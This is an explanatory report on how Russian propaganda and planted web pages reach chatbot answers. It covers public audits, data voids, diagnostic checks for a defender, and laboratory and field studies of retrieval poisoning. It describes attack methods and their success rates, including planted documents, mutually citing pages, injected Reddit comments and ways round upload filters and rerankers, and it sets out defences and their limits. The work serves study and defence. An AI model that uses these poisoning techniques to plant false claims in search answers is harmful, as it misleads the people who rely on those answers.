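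Timing may also have played a part. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. By then, companies had had time to block Pravda's sites, and NewsGuard's article was itself a new page debunking several of the claims. Both samples are also smaller than they look. Repeated sessions of one chatbot mostly gave the same answer, so the 34 citations came from just five combinations of a question and a chatbot. Changing one question could have changed the total a lot.

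### How a flood and a void can both be to blame

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained their results better than grooming did. They reasoned that a successful grooming campaign would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But the links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions, where a chatbot that searched would have found little else.

However, a flood that works by filling voids would produce the same pattern. Sadeghi (2025) made this case in *AI and Data Voids*, written for NewsGuard. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media announced the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Hardly anything else online used the name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. When NewsGuard asked the chatbots about the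 Bucha massacre, which reporters had covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity.

Planted pages are retrieved mostly when few other pages cover the subject, so a network that publishes on everything should show up mainly on thinly covered subjects, whether or not its owners planned that. The absence of Pravda links on broad questions is good evidence that the network has little influence over well-covered subjects, but much weaker evidence about its influence over thinly covered ones.

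Alyukov and colleagues accepted that a campaign could target particular voids. They doubted that this one did, because it copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, including stories that Western media have already covered thoroughly. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but the network's pages could still have an effect if they land in a void by accident.

The void explanation undermines the more alarming claims about volume. If nobody else has written about an invented pilot, one page may be enough to put the pilot into an answer, and the other 3.6 million may contribute nothing. Only experiments with placed pages can show whether the flood mattered, by comparing the effect of one page with the effect of fifty. The result would change little for the clinic's defender, since the remedy in either case is a reliable page about the specific story. It matters more to a government deciding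 whether to spend money on sanctions against the network or on local journalism.

### The audits that followed

Later audits used different questions and counted different things. For *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025), of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. Of these answers, 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network, so grooming by Pravda doesn't explain most of the 18%. A citation also isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for details of how NATO is using Ukraine as a proxy will probably get some Russian sources. *Talking points* states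 that outsiders lack the data to judge whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested 50 lurid claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 16.6% of answers from five models treated the material as legitimate or endorsed it, and 52% rejected or debunked it. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user about the sanctioned source. Counting those as failures too gives 47.5%. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only through its developer interface, and Mistral objected that the study had tested a raw model rather than its finished product. *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post by the commentator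 flyingpenguin, argued that the questions were leading and that Demos had not shown that Russia rigged the websites to influence AI.

The highest rate came from questions chosen to be hard. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media ignored, then used them to write questions for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Both models repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. An answer counted as repeating the claim even if it attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. If only those answers count as failures, the rates fall to about 20% and 34% of all answers, still far above 5%.

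Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, tried to remove researchers' influence over the choice of questions. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, or about three per question from each model. Fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Gemini was best at not citing Kremlin sites, Claude was best at correcting Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely sided with those views. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to small sets of questions.

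| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, leadingly and with hostile intent | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, from broad to obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war, in five languages | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
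| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned group | Treating the material as legitimate or endorsing it | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim in any form | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Questions generated from Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Two other 2026 reports are easy to misread beside these figures. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covers a Reporters Without Borders investigation that found most chatbots give users access to sanctioned outlets, which is different from endorsing them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that used 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.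 According to its full headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

Together, the audits suggest that leading chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin propaganda when asked a general question about Ukraine, but often do when asked about an obscure claim that only Kremlin sites have covered. A false story about a local clinic is much more like the obscure claims, so the low average rates in large audits offer little reassurance to someone defending the clinic.

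### Six checks on a suspicious answer

The clinic's defender can investigate the answer without special access by running six checks in order and saving every answer with its date, the name of the service and the exact question.

The defender should start by asking the same question at least ten times, in a new conversation each time. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified statement that Russia had captured it. *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), an older audit of three chatbots, also found substantial variation between answers to the same prompt. If a service repeats the clinic story in one answer out of five, a single question will miss it 80% of the time and ten questions will miss it about 11% of the time. Even twenty answers in a row without the story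 don't rule out a rarer problem, because a service that repeats it one time in ten will still produce such a run about 12% of the time.

Repeating the test a week later is also useful. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that chatbots sometimes corrected an error within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, and sometimes kept repeating it. A claim that appears in nearly every answer for weeks has a stable source, but repetition alone can't show whether that source is a web page or the model's training.

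The next check is to ask the question several times with web search off, then several times with it on. If the story appears only with search on, the service is almost certainly retrieving it. If it appears with search off, the model may have learned it or may just be repeating what the question suggested. An open question, such as what controversies the clinic has had, helps to separate these possibilities. If the model, without search, gives the vaccine story with details that weren't in the question, it has probably learned it. Models can learn propaganda from their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) showed that an older model without search completed a Russian state media article almost word for word. Dates can also settle the matter, since a model can't have learned a story that first appeared after its training data ends.

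Not every service has such a switch, and some determine automatically when to search. Alyukov and colleagues left that to the chatbots, as ordinary users do, so their study can't show which of the 21 false answers came from retrieved pages. Turning search off through the developer interface can also mean testing a different model from the one the public uses, which OpenAI complained about to Demos.

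If search is involved, the defender should open every page the answer cites and check whether it contains the claim. Some cited pages will not mention it, and others may contradict the answer. An odd figure or misspelled name that appears in both the answer and one of the pages is strong evidence that the model used that page. Several citations may also come from a single source. ISD found ChatGPT citing an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from the Russian state outlet RT, so a blocklist of Russian domains would have missed the repost.

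Citations don't show every source a service has used. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so it had to work out the sources from the text of the answers. Removing a cited page also may not stop a service from repeating the claim. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped linking to Pravda but still repeated its stories from other propaganda sites. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without the exclusion. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

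The fourth check is how the answer treats the story. An answer can state it as fact, attribute it to someone without comment, attribute it with a warning, reject it or leave it out, and these results need separate counts. A good answer can still include an alarming link. One chatbot in NewsGuard's test correctly said there was no evidence that Trump had ordered the closure of an American base in Greece, but listed three Pravda articles claiming that he had. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim. Only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and ten said that reports conflicted. For a clinic, an answer that mentions "conflicting reports" about sick children might do nearly as much damage as a false statement. The counts measure how bad the answers are, but they don't show how the story got into them.

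Next, the defender should change the wording in two ways, one at a time. The question can go from specific to general, starting with "Did the clinic's March vaccines make twelve children ill?" and ending with "Is the clinic safe?" It can also go from leading to neutral, from "Why did the vaccines make children ill?" to "Did the vaccines make children ill?" A story that appears only under the specific wording suggests a data void. One that appears when a parent asks only whether the clinic is safe has spread further, ranks well, or is part of what the model learned. If the story appears only when the question assumes it, the wording is probably the main cause. These tests can't show how often parents use each wording, and only the companies have that information.

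The last check is to search for the story under several wordings and count the reliable pages among the top results that deal with it specifically, rather than with the clinic or vaccines in general. Pages copied from one another count as one, and pages that an AI system can't read don't count. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers usually put their articles behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar is free to all. The service may therefore be unable to read a thorough local newspaper investigation that clears the clinic.

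The defender should count the hostile pages in the same way. If there are no reliable pages, a single hostile page indicates a plain void, while forty look like a flood that has filled one. Alyukov and colleagues inferred their voids from how obscure the claims were, so a direct count would be better evidence for any one claim. Even so, forty bloggers who believed the claim might have written the forty pages independently, and a single page might account for the whole effect on the answer.

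| What the checks show | Likely cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The story appears in one or two answers out of twenty | Random variation between answers | A page that has just entered or left the search results |
| It appears only with search on, and a cited page contains it | The service retrieved that page | An uncited page with the same story |
| With search off, an open question brings it up in detail | The model learned it in training | A hidden search, or memory of earlier conversations |
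| It appears only when the question assumes it is true | The wording of the question | A weak void, where the model has little evidence against the premise |
| It appears only under specific wording, with few pages of any kind on the story | A data void | A lucky guess that happens to match the story |
| It appears only under specific wording, with many hostile pages and few reliable ones | A flood that has filled a void | One influential page among many that have no effect |
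| It appears under general wording despite many reliable pages | Hostile pages that rank well, or a claim the model has learned | Reliable pages that AI crawlers can't read |

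## How planted documents take over a retrieved answer, and why filters miss them

Laboratory experiments can test whether forty hostile pages do more than one would alone, which audits of public chatbots can't show. Researchers build the searchable collection themselves, add a known number of false documents and compare the answers before and after. Their experiments show that a handful of documents can take over the answer to one question, and that most filters look for signs these documents don't have. But nearly all the experiments put the documents straight into the collection or the search results, so the success rates apply only once a planted page has got in.

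### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

A planted document works only if the system retrieves it for the question and the model then gives the planted answer because of it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*. Text that meets one condition may fail the other. A page that contains only the words "Did the clinic's vaccines make children ill?" matches that question perfectly but contains no answer for the model to repeat. A vivid account of one sick child might lead the model to give the planted answer, but the system may never retrieve it for that question.

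Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions with short answers and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They added five documents per question, each supporting the wrong answer, to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. They did this without seeing the collection or having access to the search component or the answering model. The system retrieved five documents per question, and the model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. Without the planted documents, it had answered 70% correctly.

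They also tried documents that met only one of the conditions.

| What the five planted documents contained | Share of the retrieved places they took | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Text tuned to sway the model, with no regard for the search | 0% | 2% |
| An ordinary false passage | 48% | 69% |
| Text designed to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The ordinary false passages are the closest match to the clinic's problem, because people who spread a false story usually write it without thinking about search systems. Here, such passages were enough to take over the answers to most questions.

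In Zou and colleagues' tests, the size of the collection made little difference. Planting five documents per question still succeeded 95% of the time with 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million. However, *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which larger collections did weaken the attacks. These results could both hold if success depends on how many other documents address the same question. Zou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five documents and genuine ones filled the extra places.

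*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number of planted documents to one per question. But *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier tests often used very short documents. Real systems split long pages into passages before indexing them, and the earlier attacks worked only when this step was missing.

Rerankers, which score the search results a second time, also give some protection, though they weren't designed as a defence. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack on a smaller model and got the planted answer 72.6% of the time. Adding a reranker trained only on honest documents cut this to 34.8% or 31.6%, depending on the reranker. The success rate of one version of the single-document attack fell from 85.8% to 3.0% or 7.0%, while that of ordinary false passages fell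 only from 37.0% to 27.6% or 30.2%. Rerankers therefore seem to remove most of the advantage an attacker gains by tuning text for the search, but they do little against plainly written falsehoods. Yang and colleagues then built an attack that got past the rerankers.

AI search services commonly rerank the documents they retrieve, so 97% is too high an estimate for them. About a third is a more reasonable starting estimate for a small model whose candidate documents already include several false ones.

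### What a filter at upload can see

Stopping a planted document takes the least work at upload, before it can reach any answer. But *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, August 2026) shows why this is difficult when several documents are used together.

In one experiment, a system retrieved ten documents per question from a collection of 100,000. Two planted documents took two of the ten places, six took six, and ten took all ten. With all ten in place, the planted claim appeared in 88% of answers, up from none before they were added. The claim was an invented code that could not have come from anywhere else.

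The filter being tested looks for hubs, documents that would come up for suspiciously many different questions. It keeps a list of several thousand sample questions and rejects any new document that ranks highly for too many of them. This catches a page written to match all kinds of questions. But each of the ten planted documents was relevant to only one question, so each looked as harmless as an ordinary page.

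A filter can also examine uploads in batches, since ten similar documents arriving together might look suspicious, but honest batches on narrow topics can look the same. A clinic that posts ten pages about a vaccine recall, like an attacker, adds a tight cluster of similar documents where the collection had little before. Pathak and Sharma tried two statistics that compare the documents in a batch. Together, these reduced the number of places the attack held from ten to about 4.5, and making them stricter helped only when they also rejected every honest batch. On a second collection, made up of general web text, the attack still held about 7.8 places.

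They then trained a classifier on thousands of attack batches and honest batches, using every measurement that a filter could make at upload. It separated attacks from ordinary honest batches perfectly, but only because the attacks were in thinly covered areas and the ordinary batches were not. When the honest batches were in thinly covered areas too, the classifier did no better than chance. When set to flag 1% of a realistic mixture of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest batches on niche topics.

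A short proof explains why a cleverer filter might not help. Let *D* be the total variation distance between attack batches and honest batches, a number that is 0 if the two kinds look identical to the filter and 1 if they never overlap. For any filter that sees only the uploaded documents and a fixed list of sample questions,

share of attacks caught − share of honest batches flagged ≤ *D*.

A filter has to treat identical-looking batches the same way, so it can flag attacks more often than honest batches only to the extent that the two look different. If *D*, which measures that difference, were 0.03, a filter that flagged 1% of honest batches could catch at most 4% of attacks. That limit is certain, but the finding that *D* is close to zero in practice is experimental. It depends on the classifier's failure to tell the two apart, and someone may still find a measurement that does.

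Once people start asking questions, the operator can see which documents each question retrieves. New honest documents on a niche topic come up for a variety of questions about it, while a planted cluster comes up for almost nothing except its target question. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that flags a question when its results are mostly recent and hardly any other questions retrieve the same documents. They mixed attacks on 300 questions with 300 honest uploads, and the detector caught every attack at a 1% false-alarm rate.

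This is a large improvement on 4.2%, but the signal weakens when many people really do ask the target question, and attackers would adapt. A detector of this kind could also easily flag legitimate pages as an attack. If the clinic published ten new pages to answer a rumour that only a few parents had asked about, those pages would be recent, similar and relevant to almost no other question.

The setup favoured the attacker. Pathak and Sharma wrote directly into the collection and knew both the filter and the model that measured similarity. The system had no reranker. The answering model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and no honest document remained in the retrieved set to contradict the invented code. A larger model with some prior information about the clinic might well reject a false story about it. The researchers also created the honest niche batches artificially, by mathematically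 shifting the positions of real batches into thinly covered areas. How often real uploads fall in such areas is unknown, so the 4.2% is best read as a warning about what can happen there.

Filters that act during the search have a related weakness. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two such filters but acknowledges that they may fail when the planted document is a good match for the question. It recommends dealing with those documents when the model writes the answer.

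### Answering from each document separately

A model normally receives all the retrieved documents together, so one false document can colour its reading of the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, split the documents up. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question once from each document, or from each small group of documents. One false document can then spoil only one of these answers. The system next counts the keywords in the answers, counting each word at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. Finally, the model writes an answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the documents again. (Another version combines the model's probabilities for each next word.)

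In tests with a small number of planted documents, typically one in ten, a defense by Xiang and colleagues cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. They also proved, for 38% of the questions in a set drawn from the news, that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text contained. Experiments can't provide this guarantee, because someone may invent a stronger attack.

Xiang and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the useful honest documents outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a person relying only on those documents couldn't answer correctly. They thought this condition was reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results.

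Suppose the clinic's system retrieves five documents, has the model answer from each one whether the vaccines made children ill, and takes the majority answer. With one or two planted documents, the majority answer is still no, which is correct. With three, the same vote guarantees the false answer.

That assumes every honest document answers the question. Some retrieved pages are about the clinic but say nothing about the vaccines, so a minority of planted pages can determine the answer. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, measured this effect on RobustRAG and a similar defence, using questions with five retrieved passages.

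| Planted documents among five | Answers if every honest document helps | Answers if two honest documents don't help | Planted answers measured by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 for the truth | 2 to 1 for the truth | 23% |
| 2 | 3 to 2 for the truth | 2 to 1 for the false story | 52% |
| 3 | 3 to 2 for the false story | 3 to 0 for the false story | 59% |

The biggest jump comes when the number of planted documents rises from one to two, which is still a minority of the five retrieved. This is probably because the honest pages are unhelpful. The questions that retrieved more planted documents may also have been harder, which would exaggerate the trend.

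Across all the affected questions, the defences reduced planted answers only from 57.6% to 51.2%. They also lowered accuracy on untouched questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. Both accuracy figures are low because the test used a small model and required short, exact answers. These results are much worse than those Xiang and colleagues reported, mainly because Li and colleagues planted three passages per question instead of one passage in ten.

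A majority is harder to get than these figures suggest. All three planted passages reached the final five for 52.9% of questions when the researchers inserted them directly among the candidates for reranking, but for only 19.9% when the passages also had to get through the first stage of the search. Three planted documents could still be enough in a data void, where there may be only one or two genuine pages to outnumber.

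*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) points out that answering from each document separately also causes problems with questions that need several documents at once. A parent might ask whether the clinic gave any vaccines from a recalled batch. One page lists the batches the manufacturer recalled, and another lists the batches the clinic used. Neither page answers the question alone, so a system that reads them separately has no useful answers to combine. The strict keyword count can also throw out honest material along with the planted text.

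### Treating agreement as a warning sign

If planted documents take over an answer by agreeing with one another, that agreement may make them detectable. Li and colleagues built a detector called CoordGuard on this idea. It does not assess which claim is true.

CoordGuard scores each pair of retrieved passages by multiplying their similarity to each other by the lower of their similarities to the question. Two passages with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.8 and 0.6 to the question, score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The detector links pairs that score well above the typical pair for that question, and the linked passages form groups. It then picks the group that is most similar, most relevant and largest. One mode always removes that group before the model answers, while the other removes it only when the score is higher than honest results usually produce.

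The detector's always-remove mode cut planted answers from 57.6% to 16.7%. It works best against several planted documents. In a controlled test, it left planted answers at about 7% to 8% with two or three planted passages, but at 21% with only one, because a single planted passage has no other to match. The separate-answer defence has the opposite weakness and fails when there are several planted documents.

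The detector often flags honest sources that agree with each other. The always-remove mode took out passages for about 90% of untouched questions, and accuracy on those questions fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. Most of the loss came from questions whose answer appeared in one tight cluster of passages. For the clinic, that cluster might be a health inspector's report, the local newspaper's account of it and the clinic's own summary. All three say that nobody fell ill and closely match the question, so the detector would remove them together.

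The more cautious mode does less harm. With a threshold that about 10% of untouched questions exceeded, accuracy fell slightly, to 30.8%. But planted answers rose to 32.5%, and the detector acted on only about half of the attacked questions. Agreement among honest documents overlaps too much with agreement among planted ones for any threshold to separate them cleanly. CoordGuard scored between 0.66 and 0.74 across seven similarity measures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

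Removing the planted passages also usually doesn't restore the right answer. Of the questions whose answers had been taken over, only 21% got the right answer after filtering. Another 12% still got the planted answer, and 61% got an answer that matched neither. Replacing the removed passages with relevant ones from a clean source raised the share of right answers to 40%, but this is possible only if someone has already written accurate material on the subject.

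These trade-offs make a single success rate a poor way to compare defences. For example, a system that refuses every question never repeats a planted claim. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore sets a minimum accuracy before trying to minimise planted answers. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted documents, and with and without a defence, and found that defences sometimes introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared before. Rankings of defences also changed with the scoring rule, partly because an answer can mention a claim without endorsing it.

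### Search agents and research agents in a sandbox

Newer systems use agents that choose their own searches, read the results and may search again, which could in principle expose a planted claim. Researchers have tested this in sandboxes, where software intercepts the search results and adds false material before the agent sees them, so the false material never appears on the real web.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 recommendation tasks in health, finance, law and consumer technology, with planted pages that promoted a particular brand. An attack counted as successful only if the agent recommended that brand. Across six kinds of planted content, the success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

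The kind of planted content mattered almost as much as the model. Text hidden in a page's code or planted in a search summary succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. One fake institutional page succeeded 14% of the time. Three apparently independent pages that agreed succeeded 25% of the time, and three pages that cited one another succeeded 37% of the time. In both cases only three of the ten search results were false, so the planted pages didn't need to be a majority. An unfamiliar brand, like a new rumour, probably had few honest pages contradicting it.

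Chen and colleagues also scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the three pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the brand still moved by at least 0.3. A defender who checks only for recommendations would miss these answers.

A low rate in the main test did not guarantee good results elsewhere. In a side test, the agents advised people on add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI assistant. GPT-5.4-mini recommended a made-up add-on in all ten attacked cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none, but in eight of ten cases with no planted content it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or the possibility of such an add-on. A model that tends to reject unfamiliar names can also reject true information, which would hurt a small clinic that few websites mention.

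Instructions to check sources and look for manipulation helped the three more vulnerable models that received them, but didn't fully protect them. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, and MiniMax-M2.7's from 17.4% to 6.1%. Chen and colleagues guaranteed the planted pages a place in the results, and GPT-5.4-mini, which judged the answers, was also one of the models tested. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so the ranking may already be out of date.

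Deep-research agents run many searches and combine what they find into a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether running many searches protects the report from planted content. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a cable contract, to three openly available agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, mainly Reddit. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for differently worded questions.

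For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the page of this kind that came up most often. Whenever it appeared, their software added about 13 words to the search summary, as a user's comment might. The added words recommended a made-up product or business.

| Agent | Runs in which the altered page came up | Reports that named the fake, in all runs | Reports that named it, when the page came up |
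|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

One comment on a well-placed page influenced between a fifth and just over a third of the reports, so an attacker would not have needed to flood the web or even publish a new page. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the added text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that could have named the fake still did so.

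Results varied a lot by topic. When the altered page came up, a fake roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. For two topics about dietary supplements, the altered pages almost never came up, apparently because health authorities and similar sources dominated the results. A later test used 460 questions, adapted from Reddit posts, about supplements with little reliable evidence behind them. The altered content came up for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of reports named the made-up compound. Good coverage by reliable sources thus seems to protect a subject from planted content, which is consistent with the idea of data voids.

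Ordinary filters did badly here because they flag strange text. One common method measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, since some attacks produce gibberish. The planted comments were more predictable than real Reddit comments, so the filter would have removed real comments first. Checking the finished reports didn't work either, because a report with the fake recommendation was more similar to its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

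Blocking every site with user posts stops the attack. It lowered one agent's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although Zhang and colleagues doubt that the score measures what is lost. People looking for product advice often search specifically for first-hand experience. An agent that ignored user posts about the clinic would miss any genuine complaint from a patient along with the false story.

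The test has limits. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and the researchers chose topics on which Reddit was likely to appear. They did not test how long moderators would leave such comments up. They couldn't safely attack commercial agents, but they did examine those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% from OpenAI's, so the risk probably differs widely between products.

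### Repetition against source quality

The most direct evidence on whether a defender's one excellent source counts for more than an opponent's ten poor ones comes from *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two small tables that disagreed about one fact concerning a person, place or organisation. They invented all the content so that the models couldn't rely on anything learned in training. They then labelled each table with a made-up source and measured how the label changed the probability of each answer.

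The models did favour some sources over others, ranking government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition overturned this ranking, and the models responded to repeated text far more than to the number of people behind it. When two social media users each supplied the same table and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. The shift was still about 30 points when a single account supplied the table twice, which adds no evidence. When the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the models stayed with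 the government agency and the shift was only about 6 points.

In Chen and colleagues' sandbox, by contrast, extra copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference on Gemini 3 Flash. Adding pages from apparently separate sources raised the success rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. The position of the planted pages in the results had no clear effect.

In all of these studies, several documents making the same claim could outweigh a better source, or at least move the answer a long way. The results for exact copies conflict, but the tests were different. Schuster and colleagues forced models to choose between two equally plausible facts without reasoning or writing an answer, while Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a recommendation after reading ten search results. Chen and colleagues tested copies on only that model, and their separate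 sources also differed in type (an institution, a news site and a forum), so variety may have helped as much as number. For now it is safer to assume that copies can influence an answer wherever a system fails to remove them, and that separately written pages can do so even where copies are removed.

The result for the table with two names above it also matters for corrections. One page from the clinic listing three agencies that cleared it might carry less weight than separate pages from each agency, even though the evidence is the same. Nobody has tested this with real pages.

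Models can learn to discount repetition. Telling them to judge the credibility of sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained one small model to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider the sources. In a comparison between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, while the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source. The researchers don't know whether the training would work on real web pages, where repeated claims seldom use the same words and some come from people who checked the facts independently.

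## How much placed content changes the answers of live AI search

The laboratory success rates apply only after a planted page reaches the model. Two field studies from October 2026 measured how often pages published on the open web get into answers. Liu and colleagues published posts on public websites and questioned ten AI search services about them for up to 15 days. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) put one page into each of 56 data voids and questioned three services.

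In both studies, about a third of answers on subjects nobody else had written about included invented material. The added effect of a flood of posts is far less certain, because only Liu and colleagues varied the number of posts, and their main test of volume used a different subject for each number of posts.

### Tracing a post into an answer

An answer that agrees with a new post may have got the idea elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore put markers in their posts, which are invented phrases or numbers that appear nowhere else. An answer that contains a marker must have drawn on the test page or a copy of it. One topic was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a made-up engineering procedure that supposedly reduced a fault in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The team first checked that none of the ten services could give any facts about it. The clinic's defender could use a true but unusual detail in the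 same way, such as the exact number of vaccine doses the clinic gave in March, provided no other page mentions it.

The team counted citations, which are links to one of the posts, separately from markers in the text, which show that the service used what the post said. Either can occur without the other.

The main test had three topics: the invented protocol, an invented keyboard, and the much-debated question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The team posted one article per topic on each of nine websites that the services already cited often, then asked five questions per topic every day for a week. Of 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

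Liu and colleagues also report much higher rates, which count answers only from the day a service first cited a post on that topic. These rates exclude the period before a service finds the posts, and services that never find them. The same 176 answers are 17.5% of the full week's answers but 47% of the 375 answers given from that day on. The lower rate better reflects what users would have seen that week, while the higher one shows how regularly a service uses a post once it has found it.

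| Topic | Services that cited a post | Citing answers, as a rough share of all answers | Citing answers, after first citation | Answers with a marker, after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 39% | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 9% | 36% | 5% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 5% | 19% | 4% |

Assuming the 1,004 answers were divided evenly among the topics, nine posts got into roughly two in five answers on a subject with no other coverage, but only one in twenty on a widely covered debate. Liu and colleagues can't isolate the cause of this difference. Existing coverage is the obvious explanation, but they note that the team also asked different kinds of questions on different topics.

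An AI search service can cite a page without using what it says. Once Doubao had found the posts on the protocol, 23 of its 35 answers contained a marker. Perplexity cited the posts in 13 of 35 answers but used a marker in none. In all, 31 answers cited the posts on the invented keyboard, but only four of them contained a marker, perhaps because shoppers' questions also bring up real keyboards. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), which analysed answers to 602 prompts, found a similar split between services. Perplexity cited the most sources per prompt, while ChatGPT cited fewer but drew on each more heavily. A link to the clinic's statement therefore achieves little if the answer still repeats the false story. Marker counts probably miss some influence, though, because an answer can absorb the gist of a page without repeating its unusual number.

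Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a soymilk stall and a bookstore, publishing only three posts on each. Of 2,100 answers over a week, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker, compared with 17.5% and 7.5% of all answers in the main test. The rates are higher mainly because every topic was an invention and the team used the three sites that had worked best before. A post was cited in 58% of answers about an invented photography project but in none about a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread the box's name and searched for something else. DeepSeek cited nothing in either test.

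### One page in each of 56 voids

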